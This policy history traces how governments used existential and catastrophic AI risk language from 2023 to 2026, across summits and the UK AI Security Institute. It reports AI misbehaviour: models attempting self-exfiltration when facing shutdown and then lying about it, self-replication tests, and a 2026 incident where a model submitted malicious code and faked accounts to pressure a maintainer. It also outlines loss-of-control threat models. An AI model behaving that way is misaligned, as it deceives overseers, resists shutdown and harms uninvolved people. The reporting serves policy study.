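# Existential and catastrophic risk language in government AI policy since 2023

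## How did the risk of human extinction enter government statements in 2023?

Governments use the terms "existential risk" and "catastrophic risk" for the worst harms that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) might cause, including human extinction. Researchers had argued about such outcomes for years, but heads of government began to discuss them publicly only in 2023. That autumn, the president of the European Commission and the British prime minister both used the word "extinction" in speeches, taking it from a short statement by scientists and company executives. A few days after the prime minister's speech, 28 countries and the European Union agreed a declaration at Bletchley Park, England, in which they warned of "catastrophic" harm but did not mention extinction. Officials talked less about AI safety in 2025, and warnings of extinction resumed in Washington in September 2026.

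### Four terms and why officials choose among them

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. A catastrophic risk is a risk of very large harm that humanity could survive, such as a pandemic that killed ten million people. Both terms refer to the size of a harm, while misuse and loss of control refer to how it comes about. Misuse is the deliberate use of AI by people to do harm, for example to build a biological weapon or attack computer networks. Loss of control is when AI systems act against human intent and people cannot correct or stop them.

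Official usage is looser than this. The UK Government Office for Science's *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)* (2023) uses "existential risk" to mean "a risk of human extinction or societal collapse", and does not require the collapse to be permanent.

The wording of these statements matters because each term points towards a different policy. Misuse has a human culprit, whom states can pursue with their existing police, intelligence services and treaties. Nearly every country at Bletchley Park belongs to the Biological Weapons Convention, and Michael Frank argued in *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, a commentary from the Washington think tank CSIS, that agreement on AI and bioweapons should therefore come fairly easily. Loss of control has no culprit to pursue, so the remedies are technical research, testing and perhaps limits on what companies may build, which are far harder to agree on.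 The scale of harm named in a statement matters too. A government that signs a text about catastrophe can treat AI as one more dangerous industry, but if the text mentions extinction, people will ask why the government lets private companies keep developing it.

Published before the summit, the UK government's *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit* (2023) set misuse and loss of control as the two categories of risk for discussion. It illustrated misuse with biological attacks, cyber-attacks and loss of life. It gave no example of loss of control, referring only to advanced AI that people would want to act in line with human values and aims.

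### The statement of May 2023

The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation, published its *Statement on AI Risk* on 30 May 2023, as DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) reports. Politicians later quoted its central sentence: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..." The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the field's most eminent researchers, and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. A few held public office, including the US congressman Ted Lieu and Taiwan's digital minister, Audrey Tang.

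The Center for AI Safety's statement gives no probability or date, does not explain how AI would kill everyone, and makes no proposal. The organisers wanted it short because, as they explained in a preamble, people found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks. They also hoped to make it common knowledge how many experts shared the worry. In the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, its director, Dan Hendrycks, was more direct and asked governments for the same level of effort that had gone into reducing the danger of nuclear war.

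Because the sentence was short, politicians could easily quote it and invoke the authority of its signatories without defending a particular theory of how disaster would happen.

Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, quoted the extinction sentence within four months. At the G20 summit, she called it "telling" that even the makers of AI were asking political leaders to regulate (von der Leyen, 2023, *Statement by President von der Leyen at Session III of the G20*). Days later, on 13 September, she told the European Parliament not to underestimate "the very real threats" and read out the extinction sentence in full, as a warning from "hundreds of leading AI developers, academics and experts" (von der Leyen, 2023, *2023 State of the Union Address by President von der Leyen*).

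In her remarks on AI, von der Leyen used the word "extinction" only when quoting the experts' statement. She did not claim on the Commission's behalf that AI might end humanity, or say how likely she thought that was. She did endorse the warning by placing it under "real threats", and she spoke of a "narrowing window of opportunity" to guide the technology. But the measures that followed were mostly ones the Commission already wanted. She urged the Parliament to adopt the AI Act, which the Commission had proposed well before the experts' statement, and promised start-ups access to European supercomputers. Her only proposal with a global reach was for an expert body on AI's risks and benefits, modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN panel that reports to governments on climate science.

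### Sunak's speech at the Royal Society

Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister, gave a speech in London on 26 October, six days before the summit he was to host (Sunak, 2023, *Prime Minister's speech on AI*). He began by describing an eye hospital where researchers were building a model to predict heart attacks and strokes from a picture of the eye. He told the audience that praising AI in this way was the "easy speech" and that the right thing to do was to be honest about the dangers.

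Sunak then warned that AI could make it easier to build chemical or biological weapons. Terrorists could use it to spread fear and destruction on a greater scale, and criminals could exploit it for cyber-attacks, disinformation, fraud and child sexual abuse. These are all forms of misuse, listed from weapons of mass destruction down to ordinary crime. He ended with a different kind of risk, that "in the most unlikely but extreme cases" humanity could "lose control of AI completely" through what people sometimes call superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly everything.

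Sunak quoted the extinction sentence only at this point, and he introduced it with the word "indeed", as if the experts had been talking about loss of control. Their sentence names no cause, so it would equally cover a plague that terrorists designed with the help of an AI model. By placing it there, Sunak tied extinction to superintelligence in particular, a more definite meaning than the signatories had agreed on.

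Sunak immediately qualified his warning. He said this was not something for people to be "losing sleep over right now" and that he did not want to be alarmist. He acknowledged that there was a real debate and that some experts thought it would never happen. But he argued that "however uncertain and unlikely these risks are", the consequences would be "incredibly serious", and that leaders had a duty to act when the developers themselves warned of the risks.

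Sunak's argument resembles the case for insuring a house against fire, in which a small chance of an enormous loss can justify a certain, modest expense. The argument is respectable but incomplete, since he did not suggest how small a chance would be too small to act on, or how much precaution the danger would justify. Without such limits, it would apply to any imaginable disaster. He set AI apart by pointing to the testimony of the people who make it. But in its paper on future risks, his own government's science office noted that companies need investors to believe in the power of their models, and judged it "highly likely" that such incentives influenced what industry figures said in public and in private. The office was discussing predictions of artificial general intelligence (AI that performs at human level or above across most cognitive tasks), not predictions of extinction, but many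 of the same people were involved.

Sunak argued that uncertainty was no excuse for inaction, but he also gave it as a reason not to legislate. "The UK's answer is not to rush to regulate," he announced, partly because the government favoured innovation on principle, and partly because nobody could write sensible laws for something "we don't yet fully understand". The two positions are compatible if, as Sunak evidently thought, governments need knowledge before they need rules. He objected that the only people testing AI for safety were the companies that built it, who were "marking their own homework". He responded with £100 million for a government taskforce, a new AI Safety Institute to test models, a summit, and a panel of experts that, like von der Leyen, he modelled on the IPCC. None of these measures obliged companies to do anything. The government relied on their goodwill for access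 to the models, which was weak protection against a danger he had just compared, in other people's words, to nuclear war.

### What the British risk papers contained

Sunak said the government was taking the "highly unusual step" of publishing its analysis of AI risks, including an assessment by the intelligence services. The UK government's press notice for the speech, *Prime Minister calls for global responsibility to take AI risks seriously*, describes a three-part report. The parts differ considerably in how far they support his most extreme case.

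The part that drew on intelligence, the UK government's *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025 (Annex B)*, does not support the warning of extinction. It predicts that AI will amplify existing dangers more than create new ones, with cyber-attacks, fraud and other digital crime the most likely and most harmful. It also predicts that the need for physical supplies will continue to hold back terrorists who want AI's help with sophisticated attacks. The paper never uses the words "existential", "extinction" or "catastrophic". It looks only as far as 2025, so it is not evidence against a longer-term danger. But a listener who heard "intelligence communities" and "extinction" a minute apart might well have wrongly supposed that intelligence agencies had warned of extinction.

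The UK government's discussion paper *Frontier AI*, named for the most capable general-purpose models of the day, gives the fullest treatment of loss of control. It describes two ways this could happen. People may hand over more and more important decisions because AI is cheaper or works better, until taking them back becomes very difficult. AI systems may also act on their own to gain influence and reduce human control. The two can combine, since a system that already runs a great deal has less left to seize. The paper reports that many experts considered loss of control very unlikely, while many others worried that it "could be permanent and catastrophic".

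The Government Office for Science's paper concluded that, given the uncertainty, there was "insufficient evidence to rule out" that future frontier AI could pose an existential threat. To pose such a threat, a model would need to gain some control over systems with large effects, such as weapons or finance, and then be able to manipulate them while defeating every attempt to stop it. The paper described three ways this could happen: an AI pursues its goals against human interests and avoids being switched off, many vital systems come to depend on a single company's model, or society gradually becomes reliant on AI and can no longer reverse that reliance.

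"Insufficient evidence to rule out" is a weak claim, because it could be said of many things. The paper adds that many experts considered the threat "highly unlikely". It also reproduces the scale of probability words that British intelligence analysts use, on which "highly unlikely" means a chance of 10 to 20 per cent, an alarming figure for human extinction. The phrase was probably not meant to carry that number, since the paper elsewhere uses the wording "very low likelihood".

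Newspaper coverage was less careful. City AM reported in a headline that the prime minister's office could not rule out an "existential threat" to humanity, although the science office had marked its paper "Not a statement of government policy".

### The Bletchley Declaration

The summit met on 1 and 2 November 2023. In its main text, the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), the signatories identified "particular safety risks" at the frontier of AI, which they attributed to "intentional misuse" and "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". They were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and about AI amplifying disinformation. The strongest sentence in the document is "There is potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional".

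The Bletchley Declaration uses the word "catastrophic" once and does not use "existential", "extinction" or "superintelligence". The signatories did not define how many deaths or how much financial loss would count as a catastrophe. The phrase "deliberate or unintentional" covers both of the British categories. This was a real achievement for Sunak, because governments that had never publicly considered the idea now accepted that an AI system might do very great harm without anyone intending it. But Sunak had spoken of humanity losing control completely, while the declaration refers only to "issues of control", which could also describe minor faults.

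Journalists restored some of the more dramatic language. Silicon UK's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) reported that the countries had agreed that AI posed "a potentially catastrophic risk to humanity". The Declaration uses "catastrophic" to describe "harm", and it does not say that the harm would be to humanity as a whole.

Twenty-eight countries and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration, including the United States, China, India, Japan, Brazil, Saudi Arabia, Nigeria, Kenya and Rwanda. New Zealand joined in October 2024. China's presence was the hardest to secure politically, and Sunak had already defended the invitation, arguing that no serious strategy could leave out a leading AI power. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher on AI risk, thought the breadth of the agreement was its best feature. In *Comment on the Bletchley Declaration* (2023), he saw an international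 consensus on the potential for catastrophic harm and added that the test would be cooperation on concrete steps.

The signatories promised few concrete steps. They agreed to identify risks of shared concern, build a common scientific understanding of them, and develop policies based on risk, while recognising that these "may differ based on national circumstances". They also agreed to support a network of research on frontier AI safety and to meet again in 2024. They encouraged companies to be open about dangerous capabilities but did not require it. No government undertook to pass a law or to stop any system from being built or sold, and the text set no penalty for inaction.

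On the second day, a smaller group than the one that had acknowledged the danger made a more practical promise to test for it. Ten countries and the European Union, together with companies including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta, backed the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), a statement on testing frontier models. China, one of the two leading AI powers, was not among them. In *Update on the AI Safety Summit*, the British technology minister Paul Scully (2023) told Parliament that states had committed themselves to evaluation and safety research "depending on their circumstances", and that companies had agreed to support independent testing of their next models.

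The reason the Declaration stops at "catastrophic" can only be inferred, because the finished text does not show which delegation objected to what. One plausible reason is that delegates did not think the danger was near. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023 Roundtable Chairs' Summaries* (2023) shows that loss of control had its own session, and according to CSIS the view at the summit was that existing systems were "relatively easily controlled" and "do not present an existential risk". The American vice president gave another possible reason on the summit's opening day.

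### Harris and the wider meaning of "existential"

Kamala Harris was in London for the summit, but gave her main speech at the US embassy on 1 November. In *Remarks by Vice President Harris on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (Harris, 2023), she began by acknowledging the threats of AI-enabled cyberattacks on an unheard-of scale and of bioweapons that could endanger millions of lives. She said people called these threats existential because "they could endanger the very existence of humanity".

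Harris's speech was in one way bolder than von der Leyen's or Sunak's. They had used the word "extinction" only when quoting experts, while Harris spoke of humanity's existence in her own words. But both of her examples were of people misusing AI as a weapon, and the death of millions is, on the strict definition, a catastrophe and not an existential event. She did not mention superintelligence or loss of control, whereas Sunak had read the experts' warning as one about AI beyond human control.

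Harris then turned to harms that AI was already doing, which she said "also feel existential" to many people. She asked whether it was not existential for an old man when he loses his health plan because of a faulty algorithm, for a woman when an abusive partner threatens her with explicit deepfakes, or for a family when a young father goes to prison because of biased facial recognition. She asked the same about disinformation and democracy. She concluded that AI safety had to address "the full spectrum of AI risk", from threats to humanity as a whole to threats to individuals.

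This doesn't work as a definition of "existential". If the word covers the loss of a health plan, it no longer distinguishes the end of humanity from other grave misfortunes, and governments need a word that does. Harris's case for a broad meaning of "safety" is much stronger, and it doesn't depend on broadening "existential". Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) later made that case at length in *What Is AI Safety?*, arguing that the field should include all research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI, because its boundaries help determine whose concerns get a hearing in politics. One can accept this argument and still reserve "existential" for extinction and permanent collapse.

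Harris's speech shows that Britain and the United States, though close allies, could sign the same declaration while disagreeing about its subject. Neither Sunak nor Harris denied that AI might threaten human survival, but they differed over how central that threat should be to the meaning of "safety". They also differed over legislation. Harris warned that without regulation and strong oversight, some technology companies put profit ahead of their customers' wellbeing, and she called for legislation six days after Sunak had declined to rush into it.

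The Declaration addresses both frontier risks and issues such as fairness, privacy, bias and human rights. It lists those issues first, and its signatories call all of them "critically important". Jack Stilgoe, a London professor who had criticised the attention to existential risk, was "pleasantly surprised" by this breadth, according to The Oxford Scientist's *The UK AI Safety Summit brings consensus on risks*. *On the UK Summit*, a post on LessWrong, a forum where many writers take extinction from AI very seriously, criticised the Declaration for having "neglected existential risk" but still described the summit as a success. Scully told Parliament that participants had "expressed a range of views as to which risks should be prioritised".

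## Did the international summits after Bletchley drop the warning of catastrophe?

Governments have held three more summits since Bletchley, in Seoul (May 2024), Paris (February 2025) and New Delhi (February 2026). None of the texts they adopted repeats the word "catastrophic" from the Bletchley declaration. In Seoul, ministers wrote of "severe" risks instead and described them more exactly than anyone had at Bletchley. The larger change came in Paris, where the leaders' statement left such dangers out. The text adopted in New Delhi does not use the word "risk".

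The table shows how often five words appear in the full summit texts. The Bletchley text comes from the UK government, and the Seoul texts come from *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), published by Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources. The Prime Minister of Canada (2025) published the Paris statement, and India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) published the New Delhi statement.

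| Text | Signatories | US / UK / China | existential | extinction | catastrophic | severe | control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, Nov 2023 | 28 countries, EU | yes / yes / yes | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Seoul Declaration (leaders), May 2024 | 10 countries, EU | yes / yes / no | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, May 2024 | 27 countries, EU | yes / yes / no | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
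| Paris Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable AI, Feb 2025 | 58 countries, EU, African Union Commission | no / no / yes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact, Feb 2026 | 90 countries, EU, a UN agricultural fund | yes / yes / yes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

### Seoul's more exact warning

South Korea dropped "safety" from the summit's name and added innovation and inclusion as themes, as Pouget (2024) observed in *France's AI Summit Is a Chance to Reshape Global Narratives on AI* for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank. On the first day, leaders signed a declaration that contains none of the five words, but they backed the new AI safety institutes and attached a statement on the science of AI safety.

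The ministers who met the next day were more specific, naming two abilities that could make a frontier model's risks severe. The first is meaningfully helping non-state groups that want chemical or biological weapons. The second is a "capability or propensity to evade human oversight", whether by getting round safeguards, manipulating and deceiving people, or replicating and adapting without human permission.

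The second of these describes loss of control in different words, so the zero in the table's last column is misleading. Ministers in Seoul described behaviour that a laboratory can test for, whereas the Bletchley text referred only vaguely to "issues of control".

The ministers also planned to work with companies and researchers on thresholds, the points at which a model's risks would be severe without safeguards. They hoped to have proposals ready before the French summit. They didn't define "severe" in deaths or money, and their goal wasn't binding. But thresholds would have given companies and regulators a point at which to stop, which they need in order to act on a warning. Sixteen companies, including the Chinese firm Zhipu, signed voluntary commitments at the summit to identify and manage such risks. The Chinese government signed neither of the Seoul texts, so the most exact warning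 from any of the four summits lacked the signature of one of the two leading AI powers.

### France changes the subject

France had signed the earlier texts although its officials doubted their warnings of catastrophe. Anne Bouverot, whom President Emmanuel Macron chose to organise the Paris summit, had co-chaired a national AI commission whose report, in Pouget's account, largely dismissed the risks from frontier models as hype. The commission suspected that such warnings served to justify barriers to entry that would keep AI under the control of the mostly American companies already dominating it. It cited a US order requiring computing providers to report foreigners who trained powerful models, which it saw as an attempt to slow foreign developers and reinforce American domination.

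France had its own champion in Mistral, a start-up then worth $2 billion that favours open-source models. Pouget warned that the French would have to convince other countries that they were not simply protecting Mistral.

Bouverot gave a simpler reason for calling the event the AI Action Summit. In an interview quoted in Tech Policy Press' *From Safety to Action*, she said that talk of safety tends to focus on risks and so keeps people from "being on the front foot". The Paris agenda did not mention AI escaping human control. "There's no evidence of that risk today," Bouverot said, and she remembered the period around Bletchley as "a bit of a science fiction moment".

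She was too sweeping. Two months before the summit, Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, had reported that models from OpenAI and Anthropic tried to copy themselves to a new server in a fictional scenario where they faced shutdown, and that some then lied about it. The experiment was evidence of the behaviour that ministers had described in Seoul, though it doesn't show that a system could escape, because the attempts failed and the scenario was artificial.

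France also wanted investment. CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* contrasts Bletchley, which the British capped at 100 people, with Paris, where more than 1,000 people gathered and France announced over €109 billion in investment commitments.

The Paris statement covers access to AI, jobs, energy use and market concentration. It praises the Bletchley and Seoul summits in one sentence as "essential in progressing international cooperation on AI safety", and notes the voluntary commitments made there. The only thing it calls a risk is the threat to "information integrity". It does not include the thresholds that ministers had hoped to bring to Paris.

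*Leaked*, an article in the newsletter Transformer, printed a draft dated 30 January. A former employee of the UK AI Safety Institute said the draft contained nothing "except for platitudes", and the final text is almost word for word the same.

### Vance's speech and the two refusals

JD Vance, the American vice president, addressed the summit on 11 February (full text in Roll Call's *Remarks*, 2025). He said his subject was opportunity, and that safety had been the theme of an earlier summit. He warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off, and said the AI future would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety" but by building power plants and chip factories.

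Vance then questioned the motives of people who wanted safety rules. He argued that the loudest demands for regulation very often came from companies that already led the market. When "a massive incumbent" asks for safety regulations, he said, leaders should consider whether the rules would benefit the public or the incumbent. The French commission had made much the same argument, but against American companies.

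That question is fair to ask of any particular rule, since compliance costs burden small firms more, but it has no bearing on whether the danger is real. The leading companies also did not always behave as Vance's theory predicts. In 2024, OpenAI, Meta and Google all opposed a California bill that would have required the largest developers to guard against catastrophic harm.

Near the end of his speech, Vance described holding a sword that had belonged to the Marquis de Lafayette. He said such weapons are "dangerous in the wrong hands" but tools of liberty and prosperity in the right ones. This did not mean, he added, that "all concerns about safety go out the window, but focus matters". The concession was real but narrow. He had earlier promised to protect American AI from theft and misuse, and to keep adversaries from acquiring capabilities "that threaten all of our people". But because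 a sword is under its owner's control, the comparison allows for misuse but not for loss of control.

Neither the United States nor Britain signed the Paris statement. The Americans declined to give reasons, according to the Law Gazette. CSIS reported that they disliked the statement's emphasis on multilateralism and its references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, from the London defence think tank RUSI, also mentions widespread speculation about the diversity language. The BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* reports that the British government said it agreed with much of the text but wanted more "practical clarity on global governance" and more on "harder questions around national security". Downing Street denied that it was following Washington.

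Another commentary, RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, suggested that Britain's refusal, together with its continued spending on AI governance, could show a "willingness to defend the Bletchley legacy". The British explanation offers little support for that reading. The government may have wanted more about misuse, since national security includes terrorists with bioweapons, but its spokesperson did not mention catastrophe or loss of control. Days later the government took "safety" out of the name of its AI institute.

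Better evidence came a year later, when Britain and the United States both endorsed the New Delhi Declaration, which contained even less about safety than the Paris statement. If the missing warning had kept either country from signing in Paris, it should have kept that country from signing in New Delhi too.

### Does talk of extinction drown out present harms?

Researchers who study bias and other existing harms had complained about the Bletchley agenda from the start. Sandra Wachter, an Oxford professor of technology and regulation who attended the summit, called its focus on existential risk "really problematic". Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, said the concern had "drowned out a lot of the other types of concerns" and gave policymakers little guidance on what they could do now. A 2023 *Nature* editorial, quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, had likewise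 urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

One version of this complaint is that people who hear about extinction will worry less about everything else. The Zurich political scientists Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 participants, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. Between February and June 2024, they recruited 3,000 Americans for the first experiment, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons for the second, and 4,800 Americans for the third.

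Participants read five news headlines, each with a few lines of text, about either AI's threat to humanity, its present harms or its benefits. A control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the groups would see different content in the same tone. Across the three studies, they asked participants how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how great their impact would be.

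People who read about existential threats rated AI as more capable of causing them, by roughly a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but they did not become consistently less worried about present harms. In the third study, every group, including the one that had just read about catastrophe, thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

One result did suggest that existential headlines distract people from present harms. In the second study, participants who read those headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance after a correction for testing many hypotheses, and the larger third study did not reproduce it.

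These experiments address only part of the complaint. Five headlines are far less exposure than years of news coverage, and the participants were recruited online and do not set government budgets, whereas Wachter and Mitchell were concerned with how experts and officials spend their time. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same distinction. It treats the result as evidence against distraction in individuals, but leaves open the effect on institutional agendas, funding and regulatory attention.

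The summit texts offer a rough test of that larger claim. If warnings of catastrophe had been crowding out present harms, dropping the warnings should have left more room for those harms. That happened to some extent in Paris, where participants discussed AI's energy use at a summit for the first time and the signatories promised to study AI's effects on jobs, though mainly by setting up observatories. The New Delhi Declaration, however, doesn't mention human rights, bias or privacy, all of which appear in the Bletchley Declaration. A handful of documents can't settle the matter, because each host had its own priorities, but enthusiasm for growth seems to have displaced warnings about both catastrophe and present harms.

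Another version of the complaint is that talk of extinction feeds hype and investment, which then draw attention away from present harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) argues that a simpler explanation is the release of ChatGPT, which attracted the investment that in turn raised fears about where faster development would lead. The paper concedes that technology executives may distract from current harms when they resist regulation and propose to regulate themselves, but it questions whether warnings of extinction made those executives prominent.

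Warning of extinction may still be a poor way for politicians to win public support on AI. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and argued that concern rises more when campaigners talk about jobs, relationships and mental health than when they talk about extinction. It suggested that people avoid thinking about death and find it hard to connect extinction to their own lives.

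### Relief and regret after Paris

Some observers were delighted with the Paris summit. MacCarthy (2025) argued in *AI Safety Met the Guillotine in Paris. Good Riddance* that its lasting result was the opportunity to marginalise existential risk once and for all. He thought politicians had adopted the elastic term "AI safety" to discuss real dangers while placating people who feared extinction. He regretted that Britain and the United States had not signed the summit's declaration, since their signatures would have made the change more secure.

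The dangers MacCarthy considers real include chemical and biological weapons in the hands of non-experts, and unprecedented cyber-attacks. He wanted governments to stop worrying about loss of control and keep working on misuse, some of which could be catastrophic. That position is coherent, but the Paris signatories did not adopt it. Their statement mentions neither weapons nor cyber-attacks. MacCarthy's evidence for the new focus comes mostly from the British institute.

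The computer scientist Stuart Russell objected that "you cannot have innovation without safety". Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from technology, complained that the Paris summit had "guillotined" the work begun at Bletchley. According to CSIS, his institute urged countries not to sign, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the summit a "missed opportunity". Some European officials told CSIS they were considering asking for an end to the summits.

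Several side events at the Paris summit still dealt with loss of human control. A week before the summit, Yoshua Bengio and more than a hundred contributors had published the first full International AI Safety Report, an assessment of the kind Sunak had proposed in 2023. Thirty countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD backed it. Bengio acknowledged wide disagreement about how likely loss of control was, but said nobody could dismiss it as science fiction any longer. Leaders in Seoul had said they intended to use such assessments to guide their policies, but neither the Paris nor the New Delhi text mentions the report.

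### New Delhi and the priorities of poorer countries

India's summit in February 2026 drew the widest support of the four. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) counted 88 countries and international organisations supporting the declaration, while the list from India's Ministry of External Affairs has 92, including Russia, Iran, the United States and China. The declaration was easy to join because it is not binding, and the word "voluntary" appears in it ten times. The passage closest to safety says it is important to understand AI's "potential security aspects" but does not specify them.

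The purpose of testing also changed. At Bletchley, governments and companies promised to test frontier models for danger. Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* reports that one of the voluntary commitments in New Delhi was to evaluate whether AI works well across languages and cultures. Such evaluations matter to people whose languages the models handle badly, but they would not show whether a model could help to build a weapon. *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* (2026) called the summit a "decisive shift" from "theoretical hazards" to spreading benefits, though France had made that shift a year earlier.

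Many governments had never given those hazards much attention at home. For *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?*, Iluobe and Selvan (2026) read 35 speeches, press releases and statements from ten African states and the African Union, along with the AI strategies of thirteen countries and the Union. They rated emphasis on development as high in every strategy and attention to safety as low in six of the thirteen national ones. Where governments did discuss risks, they concentrated on disinformation, privacy, bias, cybersecurity and jobs, and gave little attention to the concentration of power or to advanced systems that might pursue goals of their own. Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda did not dwell on the warning at home, even though all three had signed both the Bletchley Declaration and the Seoul Ministerial Statement.

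One explanation is that governments short of money for hospitals and electricity reasonably give distant dangers lower priority. Iluobe and Selvan find this incomplete because AI is already doing harm in Africa. Altered audio clips, for example, helped inflame ethnic tensions during Kenya's 2022 election. But that is a stronger reason to address disinformation, which these governments already discuss, than to address loss of control. The study's sample is also small, language barriers excluded some documents, and official statements are a poor guide to what governments do.

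Abiy Ahmed, Ethiopia's prime minister, argued most bluntly for haste in 2026: "Our slumber worries me more than AI." Pope Leo XIV, whose Vatican had signed the Paris statement, instead used an encyclical that May to call for politics "capable of slowing things down when everything is accelerating". This was a stronger demand for restraint than any of the four summits had made. In the passage that Iluobe and Selvan quote, he worried that a few people would decide AI's morality for everyone else, and he did not mention extinction.

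## What did AI safety institutes and laws do with the idea of catastrophic risk?

The summits' commitments were not binding, but governments also set up institutes to test AI models, and legislators in Brussels and Sacramento defined the harms they feared. The British and American institutes both dropped "safety" from their names in 2025. The British institute kept studying loss of control over AI, and by November 2026 it was warning the prime minister about it, while the American institute narrowed its public mission to weapons, hacking and foreign rivals. California legislators set the threshold for catastrophe at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured.

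### The British institute

In November 2023 Sunak's government made its £100 million taskforce permanent as the AI Safety Institute. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology set out the plan in a policy paper, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023). The institute's mission was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from sudden advances in AI.

The institute's early tests were to cover misuse, the strength of safeguards, harms to society such as bias and damage to democracy, and loss of control. For loss of control, testers would look for the ability to deceive human operators, replicate autonomously or adapt when people tried to intervene. They might also track whether AI could help build more powerful AI. The institute would not regulate anyone, declare any system safe or decide whether a company could release a model.

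Peter Kyle, technology secretary in the Labour government that replaced Sunak's, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025, three days after Vance's speech in Paris. In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, Kyle said, "In the UK, we reject the doomsayers and the pessimists." The UK government's announcement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, listed chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse as the institute's concerns, but did not mention loss of control. The institute would gain a team on criminal misuse and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

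Kyle also promised that the institute's work "won't change" and told MPs that the new name better reflected the priorities its staff had "always focused on", as Parallel Parliament's *Monday 24th February 2025* (2025) records. His claim of continuity was true of weapons and hacking but not of bias, which had been in the founding plan. In November 2023, Scully had told Parliament that the institute would explore all the risks, from bias and misinformation to loss of control.

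On the day of his statement to MPs, Kyle (2025) wrote to Chi Onwurah, chair of the Commons science committee, that other programmes in his department would deal with bias. He cited Bengio's international report and wrote that risks might come "from the models themselves", and that "we cannot afford to ignore them". He had mocked doomsayers in Munich ten days earlier, but in this letter he accepted a good part of what worried them.

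The new name also changed what "security" meant. In 2023 the department had defined "AI security" as protecting AI systems from attackers who might damage them or steal from them. Under that definition, stopping a terrorist from using AI to design a bioweapon would count as safety. Kyle used "security" to mean national security, which covers the bioweapon case but is an odd label for an AI system acting against human intent with no enemy involved.

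### What the institute did next

The AI Security Institute continued to work on loss of control. In 2026 it listed alignment (whether systems behave as people intend), control and autonomy among its research areas, and it had more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year. It still covered some of its earlier interest in society, under the headings "human influence" and "societal resilience", but did not list bias.

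The AI Security Institute's December 2025 trends report included results from self-replication tests. Five leading models were good at the early steps, such as obtaining money and computing power, but struggled to copy themselves onto new machines and keep access to those machines. The institute cautioned that even a perfect score would not prove that a model could escape or would try to.

The AI Security Institute had an accident in July 2026, when models in its cybersecurity tests acted against real people who had nothing to do with the exercise. The institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) describes the worst case, in which Anthropic's Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer into accepting it. Nobody was harmed, but a real system had exceeded its limits in the outside world, which is better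 evidence than the fictional scenarios of 2024.

The institute's directors then wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). Burnham read their conclusion to a parliamentary committee on 30 November. The directors were "highly uncertain" but believed that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. They also saw "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). They were particularly worried about AI that improves itself without human involvement, the possibility that the department had raised in 2023.

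Burnham, like Sunak, said he did not wish to be alarmist. Sunak had relied on a sentence about extinction signed by company executives, but Burnham could quote his own government's testers, who wrote more mildly of "potentially significant consequences for harm". Burnham promised a cabinet committee on AI and, under Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027, an international agreement built on the principle that "humans must always retain control over AI systems" (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026).

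The institute still depends on companies' goodwill. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) pointed out that the institute has no legal power to make companies hand over their models, and that its access to them has come under threat. In October the government said it would explore using a cybersecurity bill to protect essential services from "AI loss of control risk". Its AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told companies not to release systems whose risks they could not control (Cabinet Office, *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks*, 2026), but no British law required them to comply.

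### The American institute and the international network

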